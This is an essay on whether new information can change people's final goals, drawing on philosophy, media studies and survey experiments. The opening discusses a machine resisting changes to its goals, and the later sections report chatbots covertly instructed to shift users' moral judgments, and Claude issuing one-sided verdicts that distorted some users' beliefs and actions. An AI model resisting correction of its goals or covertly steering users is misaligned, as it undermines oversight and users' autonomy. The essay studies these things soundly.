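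A machine's reason to preserve its goals can be outweighed. A machine that wanted benches might do well to accept a credible offer to build a trillion of them on condition that it came to love lampposts. A machine whose final goal was to do whatever its makers would want after careful thought might even welcome some changes to its lesser aims. A machine that wanted to keep its goals could also damage them by mistake before it was clever enough to avoid doing so. Moreover, goals need protecting only if something could change them. The argument gives us a reason to expect machines to resist new goals, but it doesn't show that learning could never produce them.

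In 1998, Bostrom suggested that if a superintelligence keeps its creators' values, those values may determine what eventually happens. His track hypothesis holds that the future contains a number of possible tracks, each leading to the arrangement of matter that best satisfies a particular value. We might then predict the direction of history from what a few people wanted at the start, which goes against Vinge's picture of an unknowable future. Bostrom granted that we still might not be able to work out what the final arrangement would look like, or imagine living in it.

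### Why people may be different

Bostrom's comment is consistent with people behaving quite differently. He wrote that a tendency to rebel in favour of a worthy goal was at most a law of human psychology, and he doubted even that.

Few people have anything like the photographer's table of utilities. If asked how much better a fine Sunday is than a wet one, most of us would make up a number, and we might give a different one after a day out. Savage showed that we can represent coherent preferences with fixed utilities. Psychologists would have to find out whether a real person's preferences stay coherent for twenty years, because no theorem can establish that.

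People also handle information worse than Good's agent does. Ahmed and Salow note that his proof assumes an agent who knows in advance that she will revise her beliefs correctly. They cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who found that the theorem can fail for people who forget things or think wishfully. For example, an investor who remembers only good news about her shares could end up poorer from reading the financial pages, even though her goal of being rich never changed.

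Even when people draw the right conclusion, they may not act on it. Hume observed that people often knowingly act against their own interest, and that whether a calm or a violent desire prevails depends on the person's character or present mood. A smoker may know the risks as well as her doctor does and still smoke. Here information changes neither the goal nor the behaviour, so it has less effect than it would on an ideal agent.

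In other ways, people are probably easier to change. A decision theorist can treat probabilities and utilities separately, but when a person learns a fact, it may also change what they want. Most people also guard their goals much less carefully than the bench-maker would. They pick up ambitions from colleagues and seldom mind. Some do take precautions. A man who has given up gambling may throw away the racing pages unread because they tend to revive a wish he would rather not have. His reasoning is much like the photographer's, though the danger may come more from the old excitement than from any fact about the horses.

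### Postman and Lanier on information

Neil Postman, who taught at New York University and wrote about the effects of media, made a cultural version of this argument in *Informing Ourselves to Death* (Postman, 1990), a speech to the German Informatics Society in Stuttgart. Speaking ten weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he asked his audience whether a lack of information had caused the invasion, starvation in Ethiopia, or their own divorces. He expected them to concede that the worst human misery has nothing to do with the kind of information computers supply, and he quoted Thoreau's remark that our inventions are "improved means to an unimproved end".

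Hunger is his best example. Postman returned to it in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change* (1998), saying that we have long known how to produce enough food for every child on the planet. Such knowledge clearly doesn't create the will to use it. The invasion of Kuwait is a weaker example, because Saddam Hussein may well have misjudged how the United States would respond. If so, better information might have kept his army at home, even if he still wanted Kuwait's oil just as much.

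In the Stuttgart speech, Postman also complained that people had far more information than they could use, citing 260,000 billboards in America and 40,000 new book titles a year. For several years he had been telling colleagues that, according to a Harvard study, the best way to lose weight was to eat a normal diet plus chocolate eclairs six times a day. Most of them believed him, or at least didn't disbelieve him. Postman concluded that people no longer had a coherent picture of the world for such a claim to contradict. They were like someone turning over cards from a well-shuffled pack, who has no reason to be surprised by any particular card. But he didn't give figures for how many colleagues believed him, and some may have just been polite.

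None of this conflicts with Good's theorem, which applies only to information that takes no time, money or other resources to get and use. Sixty billion pieces of junk mail a year take time to deal with. Postman's complaint does suggest that information can't supply all our purposes, because we need some idea of what we are trying to do before we can tell which facts matter. He said that a computer could not provide "an organizing moral framework". That part of the speech is out of date, since a chatbot will now produce one for anyone who asks, though coming to live by a framework is much harder than getting one from a machine.

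In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, including the beliefs that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that subjective experience is either unreal or unimportant. If people were only patterns, there would be no deep difference between telling a man something and rebuilding him, since each would just alter the pattern. It would then be hard even to ask what information alone does to a person's purposes.

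Lanier gave a different account of information in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), where the chapter *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication* compares stored information to a brick on a ledge. The brick has potential energy because someone lifted it there, and a file has potential meaning because someone put experience into it. Lanier argued that the bits mean nothing until a person with the right culture reads them. He therefore rejected the slogan that information "wants to be free", since only people want things, and on this view adding more files does not create new purposes.

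In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in the singularity, agreed with Lanier about subjective experience. So a person can take experience seriously and still expect machines to transform human life. Lanier admitted that his refusal to extend empathy to computers ultimately rested on faith. He also doubted that anyone could write software clever enough to design its own successors, an objection that looks much weaker now than it did in 2000.

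One of Lanier's examples complicates his account. He described Americans who borrow money they don't need because a credit-rating program will raise their scores for it. The bits in that program affect people's lives whether or not anyone reads them with understanding. The borrowers have acquired a new instrumental goal, though they presumably want the good rating to get a house or a car. Lanier worried that we make ourselves stupid so that the software will seem smart. If some borrowers came to care about the score for its own sake, the software would have helped change their final goals by rewarding them, without persuading them of anything.

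Postman often argued that technologies do change what people care about. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) wrote that new technologies "alter the structure of our interests". His example in the 1998 talk was memory, which people prize above almost everything in a culture without writing. Solomon had a reputation for wisdom partly because he knew 3,000 proverbs, but once people can write things down, such feats seem a waste of time. The Stuttgart speech itself has a similar example. Benedictine monks invented the mechanical clock in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries to keep their seven daily periods of devotion regular. By the mid-fourteenth century it was regulating the days of workmen and merchants, and Postman thought capitalism would have been impossible without it.

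This seems to conflict with his claim, in the same speech, that the human dilemma "is as it has always been", but an end can change without improving. Postman could consistently hold both that facts don't make people wiser or kinder and that the tools for handling facts push people towards new interests. He makes much the same distinction in *Technopoly* in discussing Plato's story of King Thamus, who hears the god Theuth praise his own invention, writing. In Postman's reading, Thamus worries that people will write at all, whatever they write.

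The two claims can both be true if the tool and the facts it carries have separate effects. The clock is a fairly good example. Merchants had wanted money long before it existed, and reliable hours made that wish easier to act on, because an employer could buy labour by the day and know when the day was over. The clock changed their circumstances, and perhaps only later their values. Postman doesn't show that the love of money grew, or that the clock rather than trade was responsible.

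Printing is harder to divide in this way. Gutenberg, by Postman's account a devout Catholic, expected his press to serve the Church, but it helped Luther break the Church's monopoly. The press made books cheap, and reading them could change people's beliefs. A German who bought Luther's New Testament and stopped paying for indulgences had changed his mind about what God required. He may have wanted salvation as much as ever, in which case Hume would say he had only corrected his means of seeking it.

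## How new information can change what people want

Most people who change their minds probably change only their plans, as Luther's reader did, but learning something could also affect a final goal. The goal might rest on a false belief, or the person might have stated it in terms that turn out not to fit the world. Some things can also be learned only through experience, and the experience may change what the person wants.

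### Desires that rest on a false belief

Suppose the father who cooks on Sundays takes a genetic test out of curiosity and learns that his younger son is not biologically his. Over the next few months, he stops wanting this son at the table. He had wanted him there for the son's own sake, so learning this fact seems to have ended a final goal.

A follower of Hume would look for a deeper desire. Perhaps the father had always wanted to gather his descendants and had wrongly counted this son among them. The son's company would have been part of that end as the father understood it, rather than a means to it, as the roast was. On learning of his mistake, the father would have excluded the son without changing his idea of whom to include.

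This explanation needs some evidence from before the test. It is a good one if the father kept a family tree in the hall and had refused to consider adoption, but probably an invention if he had always been just as fond of his stepdaughter. He might also be so angry with his wife for deceiving him that he can't enjoy the son's company, in which case the wish may return when the anger passes.

The father may instead have loved his son for the son's own sake, but only on condition that the son was biologically his. He may not have known about the condition until he read the result. Love of this sort probably exists, and if it does, information alone can end a final goal, since nothing else about the father or his circumstances had to change. Hume could still reply that the condition was there all along, and that another man would read the same result and welcome his son as before. To predict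 how more information would change people's purposes, we would need to know which of their attachments are conditional, and on what, which people often don't know about themselves.

News can also give someone a new goal. If the father got a letter from a grown-up daughter he had never heard of, he might want her at the table too. But he already had a general wish to have his children around him, and that wish explains nearly all of the new goal.

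### Goals whose terms no longer fit the world

A person can also learn that what he wanted doesn't exist, at least not in the form he imagined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, examines this problem in machines. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what its surroundings consist of and how they behave. If programmers assign a utility to each state in that model, and the machine then adopts a better model, the old utilities may no longer apply to anything. For example, programmers might tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The machine then has to translate its goal into the new model before it can make plans.

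De Blanc worked through a small case in which a machine models its world as a corridor of four cells. The machine can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The machine then learns that the corridor has five cells.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looked for a way of matching each new cell to the old ones, allowing partial matches. A good match lets either model stand in for the other. If the machine converts its position into the old model, predicts there what a step to the right will do and converts the answer back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the machine will see. De Blanc measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure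 of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and had a program adjust the match to reduce it. The best of ten runs gave these weights:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new cell's utility is the average utility of the old cells it matches, weighted by the numbers in its column. New cell 5 matches the old right end completely, so its utility is 1 and the others have a utility of 0. The machine therefore walks to the far end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

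The answer would be less obvious if the machine's goal had been to stand in old cell 2. The same weights would then give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although the original goal gave every cell except one a utility of 0. Matching old cells to new ones by counting from the left would have given the middle cell nothing. Learning the length of the corridor forced the machine to reinterpret its goal, but de Blanc supplied the rule for doing so. He called his method ad hoc and admitted that it would take too much computation for large models.

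Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build a machine usually want it to change something in the world, and an input signal is only a proxy that the machine might manipulate. Similarly, a father who wanted only to feel that his children were happy could keep that goal whatever he learned about them, but few fathers would say that feeling is all they want.

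De Blanc noted that people face ontological crises too, and suggested studying how they resolve them. Parfit's readers may be an example. A man who wants to survive and comes to accept Parfit's view might want someone with his memories and plans to exist, or he might want his living body to carry on. Both fit his old wish equally well, because in ordinary life his memories had always stayed with his body.

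Two people who shared a goal could learn the same fact and end up with different goals. Information alone can make the old goal unusable, but it doesn't determine the new one. Some people may choose by temperament, and others may adopt their friends' reinterpretation of the old goal. Many will probably keep using the old words and never notice that they had a choice.

### Learning by living through something

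In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses knowledge that people can't get from a report. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like in a way that nothing else could, and personally transformative if it changes what the person most cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child, which often does both. A woman who has no children can't imagine what it will be like to love the child she might have, so Paul thinks she can't assign that outcome a value by imagining it. Her values may also change once the child arrives. The photographer who was wondering whether to ring his brother-in-law already had a fair idea of what selling insurance was like, so his only problem was that his values might change.

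The woman could ask other parents, and a machine with records of millions of them might predict fairly accurately how satisfied she would be in ten years. Paul replies that if she relied on such evidence alone, she would be giving up the attempt to choose from her own point of view. She suggests that the woman ask herself instead whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. But people often rely on other patients' reports when deciding on an operation, and they don't usually feel that someone else has made the decision. Paul is more convincing about the limits of the forecast. Even if the woman believed it completely, she would know only that she was likely to acquire a mother's preferences, and she would not yet have them.

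Parenthood is a poor test of what information can do by itself. A new mother learns what it is like to have a child, but she also loses sleep, goes through hormonal changes and becomes responsible for a helpless baby. Paul also discusses a purer case, Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what red looks like, and very little else about her needs to change. She might come to like red curtains, but it is hard to see why she would give up science or stop loving her friends.

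Agnes Callard offers a rival account in *Aspiration* (2018). Paul's examples suggest that a person makes a choice and then finds she has new values, but Callard thinks people often work towards new values for years while only partly understanding them. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. Only someone who already loves music fully grasps the reason for listening to it, so the student relies on other reasons, such as wanting a good grade, while knowing that they aren't good enough. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a better one.

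The student is trying to want something that she doesn't yet want. Someone who agrees with Hume might say that she already has a final goal, being a cultured person, and that the class is a means to it. But she would think the class had failed if, when it was over, she still listened to symphonies only to be cultured. Callard's account therefore allows people's final goals to change partly through their own work.

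Paul and Callard may well be describing different people. Some parents prepare for years, and others are astonished by what they feel in the first week. In either case, being told things isn't enough to change what someone wants. The music student could read every programme note in the library and still not enjoy the music, and she would probably do better to spend the time listening.

### Cable television in Indian villages

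Philosophers can show that people's goals can change, but not how often they do. Economists have looked for such changes in places where television spread within a few years and brought people a lot of new material.

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied the arrival of cable television in rural India. They used a survey that followed 2,700 households, each with at least one member aged 50 or over, in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. Twenty-one of the villages got cable for the first time in the second or third year. They compared the changes in women's answers there with the changes elsewhere, allowing for income and for differences in earlier trends.

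NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that after cable arrived, women accepted fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Jensen and Oster also found that women gained autonomy and had fewer children. These changes showed up in the same year that cable arrived, surprisingly fast for attitudes that many scholars considered deeply rooted.

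The preference for sons matters most here, because it could be a final goal. It could also be instrumental, since parents may expect a son to support them in old age and a daughter to cost them a dowry. A woman who saw on television that daughters can earn good salaries might lose interest in having a son without changing any deeper wish. Asking her which sex she wants her next child to be wouldn't show whether what she values for its own sake had changed.

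Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data. They reproduced most of the results, but found that cable had no effect on women with no education, who made up 53.8 per cent of those surveyed. They also looked separately at the six questions about beating and found that cable had no effect on the answers to three of them.

Jensen and Oster had described this question as asking whether a husband could beat his wife if her family failed to provide the expected jewellery or money. About 80 per cent of the women in Tamil Nadu appeared to say yes, compared with 3.1 per cent in a national survey. The interviewers had actually asked about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left this question out, the effect of cable on tolerance of beating became smaller and only marginally significant. When they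 counted a woman as intolerant only if she rejected beating in every situation, the effect disappeared. They also warned that the survey had little power to detect effects of this size, so even its significant results might be flukes.

Even if the effects are real, we can't tell from the study whether facts produced them. Jensen and Oster describe cable as bringing "new information about the outside world and other ways of life", but it also brought attractive characters to imitate and something to do in the evening. Because cable reached a whole village, a woman might have changed her views under pressure from her neighbours without watching much herself. She might also have learned which answers an educated interviewer hoped to hear. That last explanation applies less easily to births, but the result for births could still be a fluke, as Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn.

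### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil offers a larger test, with more evidence about what people were watching. The average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no policy of reducing births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over roughly the same period, most households acquired a television. Many watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, on the network Rede Globo, which showed families much smaller than the viewers' own. In 115 of these programmes, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21 per cent had one.

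*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas that received Globo's signal at different times. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was half a percentage point lower, a reduction of 5 per cent. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a similar reduction. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), which quotes these figures, the signal could account for about 7 per cent of the total fall in fertility. The effect was modest, and most of the decline must have had other causes.

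In an earlier version of the paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) describe how Brazilian governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo expanded first into areas where families were already getting smaller. They also found that fertility in an area began to fall only after the signal arrived, and that Globo's presence in neighbouring areas didn't predict local births. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Indian study offers, partly because the Brazilian census covered the whole country over two decades.

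Evidence also suggested that the stories themselves mattered. In areas with the signal, the chance that the twenty most popular baby names included that of a main character from that year's *novelas* was 33 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere. Births fell more among women close in age to the heroines. The arrival of a rival network, SBT, had no significant effect on fertility. It showed imported programmes that Brazilians generally didn't see as realistic pictures of their own society. If births had fallen only because television left couples with less time or energy for each other, SBT should have had an effect too.

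The names are particularly hard to explain as a response to facts, because parents who name a baby after a character have probably come to admire the character or to like the sound of a name they have heard every evening for months. So the Brazilian evidence suggests that the characters acted as role models, although fiction can also inform people. A woman who had only known large families might learn from a *novela* that other women lived differently and that nobody thought less of them.

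It is less clear that anyone's final goals changed. The census recorded births but not what people wanted. The effect was concentrated among women over 25, which suggests that many decided to stop having children earlier rather than to start later. Births also fell more after *novelas* about people who improved their social position. Parents who had always wanted to improve their own might have concluded that a smaller family would help, in which case they had only found a new means to an existing goal. Or they might have come to want the heroine's life for its own sake. La Ferrara and her colleagues' evidence fits both explanations.

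### Facts about inequality and taxes

A survey experiment can come much closer to giving people facts and nothing else. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports a series of online experiments with about 10,000 Americans. The main experiment ran between January 2011 and August 2012, and 3,741 people completed it. A randomly chosen group saw where their own household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if everyone had shared equally in growth since 1980. They also saw a chart showing that the economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high, and they learned that only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates pay the federal estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. The other participants answered the survey questions without seeing this information.

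| Share of respondents who said that... | Without the information | Change with it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 |
| the rich deserve their income | 18% | −5 |
| taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 |
| the minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 |
| they usually trust the government | 16% | −3 |
| the estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 |

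The information made people considerably more worried about inequality, but it hardly changed the policies they favoured, except that their views on the estate tax changed substantially. The average tax rate they wanted for the richest 1 per cent rose by less than one percentage point, from about 30 per cent, and support for food stamps did not rise significantly.

Someone who had always disliked inequality would naturally worry more about it on learning that there was more of it than he thought, without adopting a new value. The fall in the share of people who thought that the rich deserved their income is closer to a moral change, but even that judgment depends partly on beliefs about how people get rich. So the experiment is a fairly clear example of facts changing how people apply their values, but it gives little evidence that the values themselves changed.

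People who became more worried about inequality still didn't want the government to do much more about it, partly because they didn't trust it to do it well. In a follow-up experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues lowered people's trust in government by asking them about things like lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. Their support for most programmes to help the poor fell too, although their views about how much poverty or inequality there was didn't change. In another experiment, people saw what food stamps and the minimum wage would do for a family at the poverty line, and more of them then supported these policies. This fits Hume's view, since these people already had the goal and doubted the means.

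The estate tax result is an unusually good example of a wish that rested on a false belief. In one control group, only 12 per cent of people could identify the correct share of estates that pay the tax. A month later, Kuziemko and colleagues resurveyed the participants from one round. Only 145 of 1,039 answered, but among them 58 per cent of the original effect remained. Still, most people favour or oppose an estate tax as a way to protect their family's savings or give children a more equal start, and the new fact changed their view of what the tax would do for those goals.

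The slide about the estate tax had done more than state a fact. It included a picture of a mansion and a remark that the tax could help "level the playing field". Kuziemko and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which some people saw only this slide and others read four dry sentences containing the same fact. The approximate results, after adjusting for differences between the groups, were as follows:

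| | No information | Slide with mansion | Four dry sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what share of estates pay | 12% | 44% | 50% |
| Wanted a higher estate tax | 21% | 50% | 32% |

The dry version taught the fact slightly better but raised support by 11 percentage points rather than 29. So the bare fact changed some minds, but the mansion and the slogan seem to have produced more than half of the effect. This is the clearest separation of information from persuasion in any of these studies, though some of the difference might have come from an implied fact, such as that people who pay the tax live in houses like the one pictured.

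The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. In the main experiment, 20 per cent of those assigned to see the information dropped out, compared with 9 per cent of the others, but Kuziemko and colleagues found that the people who finished were similar in both groups. Dropout was about equal in the shorter follow-ups. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading the information. People who had better information for ten years might change more, but none of these experiments could show that.

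### Conversations with AI

A chatbot can supply facts, argue, flatter and give advice in the same reply. Unlike a television programme, it can also respond to what the user says. If talking to a chatbot changes a person's values, finding out why takes a careful experiment.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults completed three rounds of the same task. In each round, they read a new dilemma, wrote advice to the person facing it and answered a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the others read a fixed reply that the experimenters had assembled from the three models' answers. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus.

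Everyone in the second round received advice from AI, so the experiment comes close to separating the effect of conversation from the effect of reading such advice. The separation is imperfect because a live chat may include a fact or an argument that the fixed reply left out. A temporary shift suggests a change of attention rather than a new purpose. A woman who has just spent ten minutes discussing whether a stranger should put his career first may still be thinking about careers when she fills in a questionnaire, and she may be thinking about something else by the next dilemma.

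Deliberate persuasion seems to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), fifty-three people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to shift the person's judgment on four of the scenarios, but not on the other four. The ordinary conversations did not change people's ratings, but the persuasive ones shifted them by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short chat. Two weeks later, the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations.

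The participants didn't realise that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. It's therefore unlikely that people were simply discovering the right answer, since a truth about a scenario should have moved them in one direction. If the chatbot used true facts, it presumably used the ones that suited its instructions.

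But fifty-three people is a small group, and it is strange that the effects grew. Kuziemko and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which persuasion wore off within weeks, including one in which the effect of campaign advertising had mostly disappeared after a week. A larger experiment might well find less dramatic effects. People can also judge an act more harshly without wanting anything new. The changes didn't extend to people's views about punishment, so they may not have been very deep.

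Outside the laboratory, people often ask for moral verdicts unprompted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. Of the ratings they checked against human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level, a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

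Sharma and colleagues separated three ways an AI model might lead someone astray. They gave the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The model might wrongly convince her that the land is scrub, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first, which would distort her value judgment. Or it might write a public comment for her that didn't express her view, which would distort her action.

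They mostly measured the potential for such distortions. Between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of conversations had severe potential to distort value judgments, for example because the user systematically handed moral decisions to Claude. Severe potential to distort beliefs was somewhat more common, at 0.076 per cent. For all three kinds combined, moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

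Users who let Claude make value judgments for them had generally asked it to. They asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude often judged the other person confidently after hearing only one side. Few users objected. A woman who leaves her boyfriend after such a conversation may have believed a factual claim Claude made about him, or adopted its standard for how partners should behave. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of character can involve both facts and standards.

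They also looked for signs that the distortions had happened. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, including cases where people sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it. They found no distorted value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depended on users showing in the same conversation that something had gone wrong. Someone whose values had shifted gradually over a year of conversations would probably not mention it, and might not have noticed.

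In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. But the share of positive ratings was well below average where there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had gone against their values. Apparently people like being given a verdict, but not if they later discover that it wasn't their own. Since users chose which conversations to rate, these figures may not hold for everyone.

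The study's definition of distortion also limits what it can tell us about purposes. Sharma and colleagues count a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, which they think each person must discover for themselves. A user who changed her values because Claude gave her a good argument, and was glad of it afterwards, might therefore not count as distorted, even though her final goals had changed in response to what she learned. To detect such changes, researchers would have to ask the same people what they wanted before and after months of conversation, and compare them with others who had received the same facts without the conversations.

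## Whether longer reflection would lead people to the same values

The chatbot experiments measured what people thought after short conversations, but cheap computation could eventually let people think for vastly longer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the researcher Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years. That much reflection might change a person's final goals even without revealing new facts about the world. It might also lead people who now disagree to adopt the same goals, or to disagree even more.

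### What thinking can change without new facts

Hume's merchant adds up his accounts and wants nothing new as a result. But people can also work out what their own values imply, and they may not like the answer. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man with three convictions. The man thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it acceptable to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These convictions can't all be right, and he can find that out by reasoning alone.

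Carlsmith's man can't use logic alone to decide which conviction to give up. He would decide that there is a difference after all, and could go on buying suits. Another man might come to care about distant children for their own sake and give away half his salary. A follower of Hume could reply that neither man would have changed his mind if he hadn't already wanted to be consistent. That may be true, but most people want to be consistent to some degree, so thinking alone probably changes some people's final goals.

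Carlsmith also describes a woman who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays a little each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers, after three swaps she will have her original ticket and less money. When she notices this, she will probably want to make her preferences consistent, which she could do by reversing any one of the three.

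Suppose she compares two cities and then compares the winner with the third. If she starts with New York and San Francisco, New York wins and then loses to Los Angeles. If she starts with San Francisco and Los Angeles, San Francisco wins and then loses to New York. Her facts and preferences are the same either way, and a faster computer would only get her to one of these answers sooner.

### What a fully informed person would want

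Some philosophers think that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. These full-information theories explain why someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water is making a mistake by her own standards. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick and limits the relevant facts to non-evaluative ones. If the facts included which things were worth wanting, a person's desires would no longer explain what made those things good.

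Richard Brandt defended a version of the theory in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that emphasized thinking about facts vividly. He proposed testing a desire by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. If a smoker who had known for years that cigarettes cause cancer would lose the wish to smoke after repeatedly picturing what that meant, Brandt would call the wish irrational. He would call it rational if it would survive this process.

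Peter Railton, another defender, saw that a fully informed person has different needs from the rest of us. She would never want to look up when a film starts, because she would already know. Heathwood quotes a similar example from James Griffin, who says it would be no favour to give him caviar before he had learned to like it, even if a better-informed Griffin would love it. Railton therefore asked what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want. The informed self becomes an adviser, who might tell Griffin not to have the caviar yet. But as Heathwood points out, the adviser might also despise Griffin for his ignorance and wish him ill. If we require the adviser to want what is good for Griffin, our definition of what is good for him becomes circular.

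David Enoch raised a more basic doubt. We replace a watch's flat battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why we should improve her desires first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the improvements give her an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone who wants to know her favourite ice cream has reason to cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them, even if she doesn't believe that one flavour is correct. This is a good answer for ice cream, but living one way of life can affect how a person judges others, and that effect is much harder to remove than an aftertaste.

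### One doctor, two orders

Suppose a young doctor can't decide between general practice on a small island and research in a city laboratory, so she arranges to spend a year in each. If she goes to the island first, she gets to know her patients and their families, and comes to care most about looking after people she knows. The laboratory then seems cold to her, and she goes back to the island. If she starts in the laboratory, she becomes absorbed in working out why a promising drug fails. Treating sore throats on the island then bores her, and she goes back to the laboratory.

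A doctor who spends a year practising on an island and a year in research knows the same things about both jobs at the end, whichever she does first. If we told the island doctor that she would have preferred research had she started there, she might become less sure of her preference, or she might think that a year in the laboratory would have hardened her. The researcher could similarly say that starting with patients would have made her sentimental. Some people would make the same choice in either order. For example, a doctor who gets seasick and hates small talk would probably choose the laboratory.

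David Sobel attacked full-information theories long before he answered Enoch, calling the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). These positions are consistent, since we can have good reason to want a fully informed adviser even if there isn't one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by the LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author, sets out his objections. Sobel thought a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to experience another without bias.

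Sobel doubted that amnesia would solve this. Even if the doctor forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, suddenly remembering a life from a different point of view might not tell her what it had been like to live it. The procedure might also drive her mad, or she might conclude, having known some near-perfect life, that her ordinary self would be better off dead. And because her outlook would keep changing, her informed self might give different advice on different days.

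Connie Rosati argued that the idea of a single adviser might not make sense. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". To fully appreciate either life, one normally has to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also thought that a person may have no reason to care what this adviser, a stranger to her, wants for her.

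Norlin was not persuaded that such an adviser is impossible. He also noted that we could ask only what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. This avoids the chameleon, but our doctor could meet that standard after either pair of years and give opposite answers depending on which pair she had lived through. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends full-information theories by counting a person's ideals about what sort of person to be among her starting motives. This helps someone who has always wanted to be kind more than it helps the doctor, who admires both kinds of work.

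crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate the person developing along many different paths, and the resulting versions would vote and strike bargains. The two doctors would tie, but they might agree to spend six months of each year in each job. No member would have lived all the lives under discussion, however, and if most paths led to madness, the mad would have a majority. The proposal's aim is practical. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004 that an AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for a machine's goals. For that purpose, a rough idea of what people would want might be enough.

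### Deciding which improved self to trust

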